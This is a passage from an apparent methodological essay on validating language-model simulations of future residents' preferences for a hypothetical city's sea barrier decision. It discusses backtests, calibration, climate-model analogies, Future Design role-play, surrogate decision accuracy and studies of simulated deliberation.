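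### How many tests one history provides

A hundred questions provide fewer than a hundred independent tests, because opinions on many of them moved together, in the same country and over the same decades. A forecaster in 1990 who guessed that Americans would become more tolerant in general would have been right about dozens of questions at once, but a single wrong guess could just as easily have made dozens of forecasts wrong.

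A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions reveal as much about the model's average bias as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions would. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3 independent tests. Asking 1,000 questions would leave the figure at about 3.3, because the extra questions come from the same history.

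Other countries add more histories, as in the 72-country data of Saha and colleagues, but these histories aren't fully independent because the countries shared television, modern contraception and the internet. Independent histories are even scarcer for long forecasts. A forecast made in 2026 for 2105 spans 79 years, and Gallup began polling in 1935, so the American polling record has room for only one such period without overlap.

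A varied test is still better than a narrow one. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues in *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker, 2009) that a climate model gains additional support when it fits several different variables. By the same reasoning, a model that predicted later attitudes to marriage, taxes and war would have passed a better test than one that predicted three attitudes to marriage.

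A model could also pass a backtest on average answers and still give a poor idea of how much the residents of 2105 will disagree. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models tend to act as an "average persona", giving typical answers with too little variety. In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 picked the numbers that people pick most often (33, 50 and 66) but chose the others much less often than people do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies. Fewer than half had checked how much the simulated answers varied, and most of those that did found less variety than among real people.

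### Longer horizons, reversals and new technology

The 1990 test covers 34 years, less than half the assembly's 79-year horizon. If the model's errors grew at a steady rate, three points after 34 years would become seven after 79, which the assembly could probably accept. But some errors grow much faster. Suppose that in 1990 one American in a thousand held a certain view, and that the odds of holding it doubled every ten years. About 1% would have held it in 2024, and about 74% would hold it in 2105, the end of the assembly's horizon. A model that missed this growth entirely would be wrong by about one point in the 1990 test and about 74 points in 2105.

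*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) gives two reasons to doubt that a good fit to the past guarantees good predictions. Small errors may have no visible effect over the period with data but a large effect over a longer one. The system itself may also change in ways nobody anticipated.

A review examined five studies in which hydrologists compared the predictions of earlier groundwater models with what had happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. Models that had matched past data well often predicted very poorly, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a significant change in it. In several cases, they had fitted the model to a record too short to show the full range of natural conditions.

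Changes in values raise the same difficulty, because different processes can produce the same past. People might become more tolerant as they grow richer, or each cohort might be more tolerant than its parents regardless of the economy. As long as incomes rise, these two theories predict much the same thing. If the rising sea destroys a third of the city's tax base and incomes fall for thirty years, they predict opposite changes in opinion. A backtest over decades of growth cannot distinguish the theories, and nobody knows which of them, if either, a language model has learned. GPT-4o missed the reversal in opinion on same-sex relations, which came after decades of mostly rising acceptance.

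New technology can also change the process. The 1990 test would provide some evidence about this, since Americans born after 1990 grew up with the internet and a model limited to text from 1990 would have been trained on almost nothing about it. A good score would suggest that the model can predict preferences after at least one large change in how people live. It is less clear whether it could do so after another. Suppose that by 2070 builders can cheaply put whole streets on floating foundations. Residents might then see the sea barrier as an eyesore and the move uphill as pointless. The organisers could describe floating streets in the prompt, but only if they thought of them first, and the backtest would not show how well the model predicts the streets' effect on what people value.

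### Questions nobody has asked

The premise that future questions will resemble past ones already looks doubtful, because Kim and Lee's system was much less accurate on questions it had not been trained on. The best contrary evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model whose training text ended in October 2019. That text therefore contained nothing about Covid-19 lockdowns or vaccine mandates, and no survey had yet covered them.

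Each prompt opened in the voice of either a strong liberal who had voted for Hillary Clinton or a strong conservative who had voted for Donald Trump. It then mentioned the pandemic, introduced one of 49 issues, such as whether masks should be compulsory in public, and broke off partway through a sentence giving the speaker's opinion. Kozlowski and colleagues varied the wording to get 358 prompts and ran each 500 times. Software then scored whether each of the 179,000 completions was closer in meaning to, for instance, "good idea" or "bad idea".

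Simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real survey respondents in 84% of cases. A reasonable observer in 2019 might have guessed the wrong direction and expected conservatives to demand the stricter measures. Earlier research had linked conservatism to fear of death and contamination, Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and some liberals had long been suspicious of vaccines.

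The 84% result is much weaker than it looks. Kozlowski and colleagues scored only the direction of each difference, which a coin toss would get right half the time. The prompt also said that the issue was controversial, so the model only had to predict which side liberals and conservatives would take. The 49 issues are also far from independent, because most of them fit the rule that liberals accept government restrictions for the sake of safety while conservatives put personal choice first. That rule would have correctly predicted the two sides on requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars, which GPT-3 reversed.

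More importantly, the surveys put new questions to an existing population, whereas people born in 2070 will be a new population answering new questions. The surveys took place within a few years of the model's training cutoff, among the same liberals and conservatives whose writing had helped train it. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for what people in 2019 would have thought about a pandemic.

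#### The case for simulating them anyway

According to Hullman and colleagues, Austin Kozlowski and James Evans, two of the pandemic study's researchers, argued in 2025 for extending validate-then-simulate to people nobody can interview, including those of the past and the future.

The strongest form of the argument is that GPT-3 did better than chance on questions about masks because it had learned which values go together and which reasons each side finds persuasive. A model that had only memorised survey results would have had no basis for answering. If these connections between values and reasons change more slowly than opinions on particular issues, they could guide a model's answers about a future that no text describes.

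Without a simulation, the assembly will rely on the guesses of officials and experts, which nobody can check either. Kozlowski and colleagues similarly argue that simulated respondents may be the best available evidence about people whom nobody can interview.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects simulations merely because they are uncertain. But "best available" is a claim about relative accuracy, and no one has yet shown that a language model predicts the views of unborn cohorts better than a naive baseline does. The argument also works better for the past, where a model can serve as what Kozlowski and colleagues call a "cultural time capsule", than for future people, who have left no text. To simulate them, a researcher must assume that the connections between values in today's text will still hold in 2105, which is a more plausible version of the premise that the process does not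 change.

Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that a model's failures could reveal when an event has changed the course of public opinion. A historian could find such failures by comparing the prediction with what happened, but the assembly will have only the prediction. Anthis and colleagues, who include Kozlowski and Evans, hope that simulations will help researchers explore possible futures. But they list accuracy outside the range of existing data as an unsolved challenge, and for now they recommend simulations only for exploratory work, such as pilot studies. They also cite Kozlowski and Evans for the point that models represent time differently from people, partly because the models' training text is not in chronological order.

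### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Hullman and colleagues object to validate-then-simulate on statistical grounds. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they set out two conditions that would let researchers replace human answers with simulated ones. The model must not have trained on any of the situations the researchers want to generalise to, and its errors must not shift the averages the researchers use to calculate their results.

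The second condition is demanding. Suppose a model slightly overstates homeowners' support for the barrier and slightly understates tenants' support. Its predictions may be close for almost everyone, and its overall average may be exactly right, but it will exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors, a researcher would need to know how people would have answered, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

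Researchers can get a guarantee about predictive accuracy if they list every situation that interests them and test the model on a random sample from the list. For example, they could list every version of a bargaining game with two to ten players and a fixed set of budgets. They can't use this method for the questions that will matter in 2105, because nobody can list those questions yet.

Statistical calibration takes a different approach. It allows the model to be wrong, measures how wrong it is on people who have also answered for themselves, and subtracts the difference:

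corrected estimate = simulated mean on the large sample − (simulated mean on the shared sample − human mean on the shared sample)

Suppose the city wants to know what its present residents think of the barrier. It simulates 10,000 randomly chosen residents, and 64% of the simulated answers are in favour. It also interviews 500 randomly chosen residents, and 52% are in favour. When the model simulates those same 500 people, 61% of the simulated answers are in favour. The model therefore overestimates support in this group by nine points, so the corrected estimate for all residents is 64 − (61 − 52) = 55%.

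The corrected figure is three points higher than the figure from the interviews alone. The model predicted 61% support among the 500 people interviewed and 64% among residents in general, which suggests that the interviewers happened to reach slightly too many opponents. The model does not have to be accurate for this correction to work. If its predictions had been 30 points too high for everyone, the subtraction would have removed the whole error.

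The method needs both samples to come from the same population, or to have weights that make them comparable. The model must not have trained on either sample, and there must be enough interviews to estimate the gap reliably. Even then, the guarantee applies over many samples, so a single estimate can still be off by chance. The gains so far have been modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

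#### Why the correction fails for future people

A shared sample for the residents of 2105 would have to include some of those residents. The organisers might instead borrow the nine-point gap from living residents. If the model also returns 64% for 2105, the corrected forecast is 55%. The table shows how accurate this forecast would be under two possible results of the later survey.

| Survey result in 2105 | Error of the original 64% | Error of the corrected 55% |
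|---|---|---|
| 41% in favour | 23 points too high | 14 points too high |
| 70% in favour | 6 points too low | 15 points too low |

The correction reduces the error in one case and increases it in the other. The error that remains always equals the gap in 2105 minus the gap today. Anyone who uses today's gap is therefore assuming that the model will be wrong about future people by the same amount as it is about us, instead of assuming that it is right about them.

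Backtests provide evidence against assuming that the gap between simulated and actual opinion will stay constant. Saha and colleagues found that models captured a smaller share of larger changes, so the gap probably widens as opinion moves away from what the training text describes. A researcher could use past backtests to estimate how quickly the gap widens and correct for it. But this correction would work only if the gap widened in future as it did in the past, so the researcher would still be assuming that past results carry over to people not yet born.

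Weighting does not solve the problem either. If the city expects a larger share of its residents to be over 65 in 2105, it can give more weight to today's interviews with people over 65. This corrects for the mix of ages only if people over 65 in 2105 will answer as people over 65 do now. The same goes for occupation, income and every other characteristic in the persona prompt. Weighting assumes that a 35-year-old nurse in 2105 will think like one today, so it leaves out the cohort differences the simulation was supposed to predict.

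### How climate scientists judge projections they cannot check

Climate scientists also make claims about 2100 that they cannot check in time. They project temperatures under several scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, of which at most one will come true. Governments rely on these projections anyway, which raises the question of whether they should rely on simulated preferences in a similar way.

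Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. They give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and work on a paper if it rains. Finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because they may have stayed in for another reason. Similarly, a model may match the data for the wrong reasons, perhaps because two of its errors cancel out. Matching data can make a model more probable, but this support is always partial. They think models are mainly useful for exploring "what if" questions and finding out where researchers need more data.

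The philosopher Wendy Parker thinks that even this is the wrong question, since scientists usually already know that a model contains simplifications and false assumptions. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (Parker, 2009), she argues that a good fit can support only the claim that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) gives the example of climate scientists who put less weight, or none, on some recent models when estimating future warming, but kept using them to estimate some other variables.

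Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, develops the idea with a case that closely resembles the sea barrier. Dutch researchers built a model to compare water policies for the Rhine delta to the end of the century. They could not test its predictions for 2100, so they examined its design and tested its parts. For example, they checked whether it correctly showed when lake levels had passed the point where serious damage begins, and whether changes to the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. Parker observes that they did not explain why passing these checks was enough to make the model adequate.

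In Parker's terms, a backtest is an indirect test, because it examines a model in circumstances that differ from those of its intended use. She compares this with testing a model of how radioactive material spreads. Modellers do not want to wait for an accident at the local reactor, so they test the model on other materials released elsewhere. If those tests took place on simple terrain and the reactor stands on more complex terrain, good results only weakly support using the model there. Likewise, a backtest from 1990 to 2024 provides less support for a forecast to 2105 the more the two periods differ.

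This approach applies well here. The organisers should ask whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, such as predicting which of two options most residents will prefer. They should give a backtest more weight the more closely it resembles that use.

Climate scientists, however, have a reason to trust their models apart from past performance and agreement between models. The models include equations for the conservation of energy and the motion of air and water, and these laws will still hold in 2105. Modellers must approximate clouds and other small-scale processes, but the laws limit how far a model can go wrong when conditions change.

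No known law limits changes in values in this way. The Swedish group's theory of moral arguments is perhaps the closest thing to one, but the group tested it over eight years in one country. The way developers build language models offers little reassurance either, because they train them to predict text without including any account of how people form their values. Anthis and colleagues use "alienness" to describe models that match human behaviour on the surface while working in ways that are not humanlike. They cite a study in which simulated people showed much stronger links between personality traits than real people do. If a model reaches the right answers differently from how people do, we have less reason to expect its answers to stay right when circumstances change.

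Parker gives the example of a climate model whose ocean has no internal currents. A scientist who knows how it was built can reject it as unsuitable for studying how currents will change, without running any tests. The case against language models is less decisive, because their training text contains a great deal of indirect evidence about how values form. But nobody can identify the part of a language model that represents this process and check it separately, as the Dutch researchers did with their lakes.

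Climate scientists also do not need to predict the hardest part of the future, how much coal people will burn, because they can make separate projections for high and low emissions. The assembly can likewise make separate projections for different sea levels, populations and incomes, but not for residents' attitudes to the barrier, because those are what it wants to find out.

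## Agreement with people who play the role of future generations

The assembly's organisers could also check the model against people by asking forty residents to answer questions as inhabitants of the city in 2105, putting the same questions to the model, and seeing whether the answers agree. Role-players like these already take part in public decisions, mainly in Japan.

### Future Design

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues began the practice, called Future Design, in the early 2010s. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reviews a decade of studies. Participants imagine travelling, without ageing, to a future year. They describe the society they would want to find there, and then write a "future history" of how the present led to it. In some versions they also negotiate with people who speak for the present generation.

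Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues ran the first experiment in 2014, with 180 students at a Japanese university, and published it in 2017. Each group of three students formed one "generation" in a chain of five. The first group chose between 3,600 yen (option A) and 2,700 yen (option B) and divided the money among themselves. Choosing A reduced both amounts offered to the next group by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. A chain that always chose A would receive 3,600 yen, then 2,700, then 1,800 and so on.

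In five of the chains, the groups simply talked and decided. In the other seven, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, although this person's pay still depended on what the present group took. Seven of the 25 groups without a role-player chose B (28%), compared with 21 of the 35 groups with one (60%). The role-players also seem to have influenced the others. Among members who played no role, 54% favoured B by the end of the discussion, compared with 28% in the groups without a role-player.

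There were only twelve chains, and each group could see what its predecessors had chosen, so the evidence is weaker than sixty independent decisions would provide. The researchers also acknowledge that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to expect. When Saijo and two other colleagues repeated the experiment in Dhaka, about 30% of groups chose B with or without the role-player. They then changed the procedure so that all three participants first chose as members of the next generation, picking what they would want the present group to do, and afterwards chose again as themselves. With this version, more than 80% of groups chose B.

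These experiments measured whether role-playing changes present choices, not whether role-players can predict what later people want. In the Japanese game there was almost nothing to predict, because the payoffs showed that the next group would lose 900 yen if the present group took A, and students almost certainly prefer more money to less. Sustainable choices can also increase without role-playing. In a Nepalese field experiment that Saijo describes, the share of sustainable choices rose from 64% to 85% when the reasons for each decision were to be made public and kept for later generations.

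The best-known use of this role-play in government was in the town of Yahaba in 2015, which Hara and colleagues studied in a 2019 paper. Japan's Cabinet Office had asked local governments for a vision of 2060. For six months, some groups of residents planned from the viewpoint of the present while others spoke as residents of 2060, wearing traditional happi coats to help them get into role. According to Saijo, the present-day groups mostly extended current problems, such as a shortage of nursing homes, into the future. The role-players were more inventive and proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park dedicated to Kenji Miyazawa, who wrote a famous story inspired by the mountain. In a later session on the water supply, the same residents proposed higher water rates, which the town then introduced.

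That is impressive as local politics, since few citizens ask to pay more for water. The town learned how role-playing changes people's proposals, but nobody can know yet whether the residents of 2060 will want the park.

### What agreement would establish

The argument for testing a model against role-players is that they are the closest thing to future people that anyone can question, so a model that answers as they do deserves some trust. SOIF's *The Promise of Future Design*, a guide from a foresight organisation, calls imaginary future persons "proxies" for people who cannot express their own preferences.

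This argument works only if the role-players' views are close to those of the people they represent. Suppose that 61% of the role-players favour the sea barrier and the model returns 64%. If 41% of residents favour it in 2105, the role-players were wrong by 20 points and the model by 23. More generally, let *d* be the gap between the model and the role-players, and *r* the gap between the role-players and the future residents. The model's error is between |*r* − *d*| and *r* + *d*. The organisers can measure *d* but not *r*, so when *d* is small, they learn only that the model is about as wrong as the role-players.

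When a language model and residents playing the role of people in 2105 give the same answer, their agreement is weak evidence that people in 2105 will think the same way. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they could be expected to disagree if they were wrong. But the residents can only imagine 2105 using present-day material, such as climate reports, films, news stories and personal hopes, and the model learned from much the same material. The two would therefore probably agree whether or not people in 2105 think as they do. *Artificial Utopia* (2025), a paper on simulating democratic reforms, similarly expresses doubt about how well language models can represent changes in values, since their training text comes from particular contemporary cultures.

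In *Future Design*, an essay for the United Nations University, Saijo (2025) explains that participants are instructed to imagine themselves in the future with their current age and experience. They therefore play a person from today who has moved to 2060 or 2105, rather than someone who grew up there. This may be a sensible way to get people to think about consequences, but it leaves out the effect of growing up in another time, which is the main thing a simulation of future people has to get right.

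Future Design also aims to change what participants value. In his review, Saijo contrasts it with the usual approach in economics, which takes preferences as given. He wants to strengthen what he calls "futurability", the capacity to find happiness in aiming for the happiness of later generations, even when it requires personal sacrifice. Real residents of 2105 may not have this capacity. In the 2014 experiment, the groups without a role-player included many later "generations", and most groups took the larger sum and left less for those who came next.

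The choice of role-players also matters. Saijo's impression from many workshops, which he does not present as a systematic finding, is that young people asked to imagine 2050 tend to think of flying cars and gadgets, while older people produce fuller pictures of how society might work. He also cites research in which people who first evaluated past decisions became more future-minded in later exercises, and he warns that facilitators can steer a discussion without meaning to. A model could therefore agree with a group of pensioners but not with a group of students, and no one knows enough about 2105 to say which group the organisers should use as the standard.

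### The charge of projection

Jae argues that role-play also projects the present onto the unborn. One example is Allen Tough, who in 1993 imagined five people living several decades later on four continents and wrote a letter from the future with seven recommendations for the present, including creating a sustainable environment and eliminating nuclear and biological weapons. Tough also asked students around the world to play future people and send messages back. Jae argues that Tough assumed future generations would want what people want now, and sees the same flaw in the Japanese exercises. The objection also applies to persona prompts, which are much like Tough's five imaginary people.

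The park in Yahaba fits this description rather well. It honours a writer the town already admires, and residents in 2060 may care about him as much or hardly at all.

Jae also argues that worries about sustainability shape nearly everything we now write about future generations. An Enlightenment thinker might have expected them to carry moral progress further, and somebody writing before the environmental crisis might have envied their leisure and luxury. If that is right, role-players in 1780, 1960 and today would make different speeches on behalf of the same people in 2105, and the differences would reflect the speakers.

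Tough's exercise can now be roughly checked, because "several decades" after 1993 is about the present. A pollster could ask today's young adults whether they would have sent the same messages. Most might well say yes, but nearly any generation would want peace and a healthy environment, so the check would be easy to pass. Asking which concerns of the 2020s are missing from the letters would be more informative.

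### How well people speak for others

Researchers cannot score how accurately role-players speak for people in 2105, but they can score people who speak for someone whose views can be found out. The largest body of evidence comes from medicine, where relatives make decisions for patients who can no longer do so. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* sets out the usual order of standards. Doctors follow the patient's written instructions if there are any. If there are none, the relative should decide as the patient would have decided, which is called substituted judgment. Relatives who know little about the patient's wishes choose whatever is best for the patient. In the terms used earlier, the relative acts as a delegate when using substituted judgment and as a trustee when choosing what is best for the patient.

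*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people, usually relatives, who would decide for them). The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

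Even these studies use a substitute for the ground truth. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out that nobody can ask unconscious patients what they want, so researchers present hypothetical cases to people who can still answer and ask what they would want. Those answers can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

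The 68% figure also needs a baseline, for the same reason that simulations of living people do. A later study of strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how misleading raw agreement can be. In one scenario, 200 patients and their surrogates said whether the patient should have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and 96% of the pairs agreed. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right more often than the relatives were. The researchers used a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If patients and surrogates had each said "yes" 97.5% of the time, independently of each other, they would have agreed in 95.1% of cases (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa is then

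(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The relatives knew what most people want, but they showed little knowledge of how this particular patient differed from most people.

Later research has found mostly similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gathers studies in which agreement ranges from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In some, surrogates did better after discussing the patient's wishes or hearing the patient talk about their values, contrary to the 2006 review. People also seem to base their predictions on their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life choices for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants predicted that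 their partners would choose much as they had.

Errors about individuals can cancel out in a prediction about a whole city, but only if they point in different directions. If every role-player starts from their own preferences, and people's preferences have shifted by 2105, most of the errors will point the same way, and adding more role-players will not cancel them out.

Some bioethicists have proposed training a language model on a patient's emails, posts and other digital traces to predict what that patient would want. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the traces contain evidence of the patient's wishes, the family can read it directly, and if they do not, the model can at best rely on correlations in the wider population. This objection doesn't seem to rule out all such models, since a model might find patterns in thousands of messages that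 a family would miss. It is stronger against simulated personas of people born in 2070, since neither they nor the population they will belong to have left any traces.

#### Predicting one's own future views

People have trouble predicting even their own future preferences. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life. The older people generally remembered more change than the younger people predicted. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years by their current favourite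 band, but only $80 for a concert now by their favourite band of ten years ago.

There are two main objections to calling this an illusion. First, people may exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case the mistake is in their memories. Second, people can expect to change without knowing in which direction. If you think you are as likely to become more conservative as less, your best single guess is that your views will stay the same. The naive baseline is based on this reasoning, so it is a reasonable forecast.

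Whichever explanation is right, a role-player asked about future views may give an answer close to present views, and a model that matched this answer would be matching a forecast of little change. The exercises in Japan did move people away from their usual positions, but the instructions encouraged them to move in a particular direction.

### What a comparison with role-players can test

Comparing simulated residents with role-players can still reveal faults in the simulation, even though nobody knows what people will worry about in 2105. Suppose the organisers ask 100 role-players for their main concern as residents of that year. Some name flooding, while others name rents, loneliness, jobs on the barrier or whether their children will stay in the city. If 95 of 100 simulated residents talk about flooding and gratitude to their ancestors, the organisers can reject the result as a caricature,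 because a real city would almost certainly contain more variety.

Comparison with role-players can also reveal concerns that the model misses. If several role-players ask who will maintain the pumps during a war and no persona ever does, the model has omitted a concern that ordinary people thought of in an afternoon, which is a defect in a tool meant to broaden a discussion.

The comparison cannot show whether the role-players' percentages or the model's are right. If the role-players split 60 to 40 and the model's answers split 80 to 20, the model might still be closer to the result in 2105. A mismatch is a reason to read the model's answers more carefully, but it does not by itself show that they are wrong.

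### Simulated deliberation against the real thing

Two studies from 2026 compare language models with living people who deliberated as themselves rather than playing the role of future generations. They test whether a group of simulated people varies and changes its mind as a real group does.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a 2017 South Korean public deliberation on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The real panel answered surveys before receiving information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. For each of six models, the researchers built 498 simulated participants from real survey records, each with one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants read short summaries of both sides, then debated in groups of six for three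 rounds.

| Share in favour of resuming construction | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The real panel's views hardly changed during its discussion, and it kept its majority for resuming construction, whereas all six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping. Every model gave the real outcome when asked directly without a persona but did not reproduce it when playing the participants, so leakage cannot explain the difference.

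The debates also had less effect than they seemed to. Jang and colleagues ran a version in which each simulated participant saw only its own earlier statements, and the final shares differed from those of the debates by at most 9 points. They then presented the same counter-argument under different labels. In every model, fewer simulated participants changed sides when the argument was attributed to "another participant" than when it had no source, but 81 to 93% changed sides when it was labelled as their own. If a simulated resident of 2105 changed its mind during an assembly's discussion, the delegates could easily believe they had persuaded it, even though it might have moved just as far without them.

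The simulation was simpler than the real event, which included expert presentations, questions and moderators, and it based each persona on only five facts. But more detail may not have helped. In another part of the study, 640 Korean personas answered eight policy questions from national surveys. GPT-6-sol missed the national results by an average of 30 points when given only demographic details, and by 31 when given a full life story. Its personas also lacked most of the variety found within real groups. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics.

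*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,980 runs in which groups of five models answered surveys on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In two-thirds of the runs, the models held a discussion between surveys. These discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, close to the 2.98 of a human deliberation. Flechtner argues that this score measures how participants talk, and that evaluations should also test whether participants' reasons and conclusions fit together better after the discussion.

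The Deliberative Reason Index tries to capture this. Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks a list of policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings correlate, and then take the gap between the two. The index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs).

If two people agree closely about the considerations (a correlation of 0.8) but much less about the policies (0.3), their gap is 0.5. A group in which every pair had this gap would score 0. If every pair agreed about the policies exactly as much as about the considerations, the gaps would be 0 and the group would score 1, even if its members disagreed about everything. Human assemblies improved their scores by about 0.10 on average. The models improved by about 0.03 when the prompt explained the norms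 of good deliberation, and they did worst on contested subjects such as begging and health care reform.

The models also began with about a third of the variety found in human groups. After discussion, the humans' views were closer together, while the models' were slightly further apart. The models' lack of variety is not very surprising, since most groups were made up of copies of the same model with the same instructions. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the models personas based on clusters of real participants' answers, and variety rose to 27.7, well above the human average of 18.8. Personas can therefore produce too much variety as well as too little, and a user can't tell which has happened without the human figure.

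Agreement about considerations rose almost as much among the models in this pilot (0.066) as among people (0.077). Agreement about policies rose by 0.104 among people but did not rise among the models. Flechtner reads this as the reverse of how humans deliberate, with models adjusting their reasons to fit their conclusions. The numbers fit a simpler description equally well, in which the models accepted each other's reasons but kept the same policy preferences. Three topics and two models are too few to decide between these readings.

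Flechtner concludes that models should not stand in for missing perspectives and criticizes proposals to use them this way, including the Empty Chair, whose users found its personas useful. Part of the evidence is a separate comparison of 54 models with 526 people, in which people scored higher on average (0.34 against 0.18). However, people consistently outscored only 23 of the models, so the result supports caution about many models but not a conclusion about all of them. Jang and colleagues think simulated debates may still help bring out arguments, but acknowledge that they had no record of people's arguments to test this against.

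### A comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to compare language models with human role-players of future generations, but some work on the human side exists. In *What Do People Say When They Become "Future People"?*, Hiromitsu, Kitakaji and colleagues invited imaginary future generations into a discussion to argue for future interests. Transcripts of such sessions would show which concerns people raise.

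A new study would need more than transcripts. The city could recruit 600 residents at random and divide them into three groups. One group would answer as themselves, another would answer as residents of 2105, and the third would predict how residents of 2105 will answer a poll. The last two tasks differ because a person may argue for the barrier on behalf of future residents while expecting them to resent its cost. Researchers would give the model the same three tasks and compare how far the answers shift from those given in the first task. If role-playing raised support for the barrier from 52% to 61% among residents and from 55% to 90% in the model, the model would be exaggerating the effect of the role. People who did not know which answers came from the model could then sort the reasons and count the concerns raised only by residents or only by the model.

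None of this would show whether agreement is a sign of accuracy, so the study should include a case where the real answers can be measured. The same residents and the same model could answer as the people of a foreign coastal town that built a barrier forty years ago. Researchers would choose 50 questions the town had never been asked, record both sets of answers, and then poll the town. They could check whether the model's errors were smaller on the questions where it had agreed with the role-players. If it was off by 6 points on those and by 14 on the rest, agreement would be some evidence of accuracy, at least for living strangers. If it was off by 10 points on both, agreement would not have indicated accuracy even in a much easier case than 2105.

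## Agreement between models, prompts and repeated runs

The organisers can also rerun the simulation to see whether the answer changes, a check that needs neither past surveys nor role-players. They can repeat the same prompt on the same model, reword the prompt, change the persona's details, or use a different model. Suppose the first run gave 64% support for the barrier, a repeat gives 63%, a reworded prompt gives 61%, and another company's model gives 66%. An assembly would probably find such similar results reassuring.

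### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A tide gauge mounted 20 centimetres too low is reliable, but it always reads 20 centimetres too high, so averaging a year of its readings does not remove the error.

Repeating a prompt tests only reliability. Increasing the number of simulated residents from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the sampling error from about three percentage points to about one, but this only makes the estimate of the model's average answer more precise. If that average is wrong about people in 2105, adding residents does not correct it.

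In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 fairly small models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. For each model, they separated the average error on a question, which all of its answers share, from the scatter of individual answers around that average. The shared part typically accounted for 91% of the variation in error. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79%.

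All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. When copies of a model saw one another's estimates and revised their own, the spread of estimates within a group shrank by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Delegates who watched simulated residents converge on one view could easily mistake that agreement for progress towards the right answer.

### How far the set-up moves the answer

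Changing the prompt or the settings is a harder test. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins used nine models, several settings for randomness or reasoning effort, three amounts of personal detail, and three ways of presenting the questions, which made 252 set-ups. A researcher could defend nearly all of them.

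The correlation between the two scores was 0.26 among the real people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. Depending on the simulation, a researcher could have concluded that the two attitudes were strongly positively related, unrelated or negatively related. Small changes in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, were enough to change the result. GPT-3.5 gave the closest match, 0.24, at a temperature of 1, but the same set-up gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

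Some of this spread is noise, because 85 people are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The human figure has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. Two random halves of the human sample typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations differed from a human half (0.26). But the range across set-ups is about three times as wide as the human interval, and it is just as wide among set-ups with a temperature of zero, where repeated runs vary least. Much of the range must therefore come from the choice of set-up.

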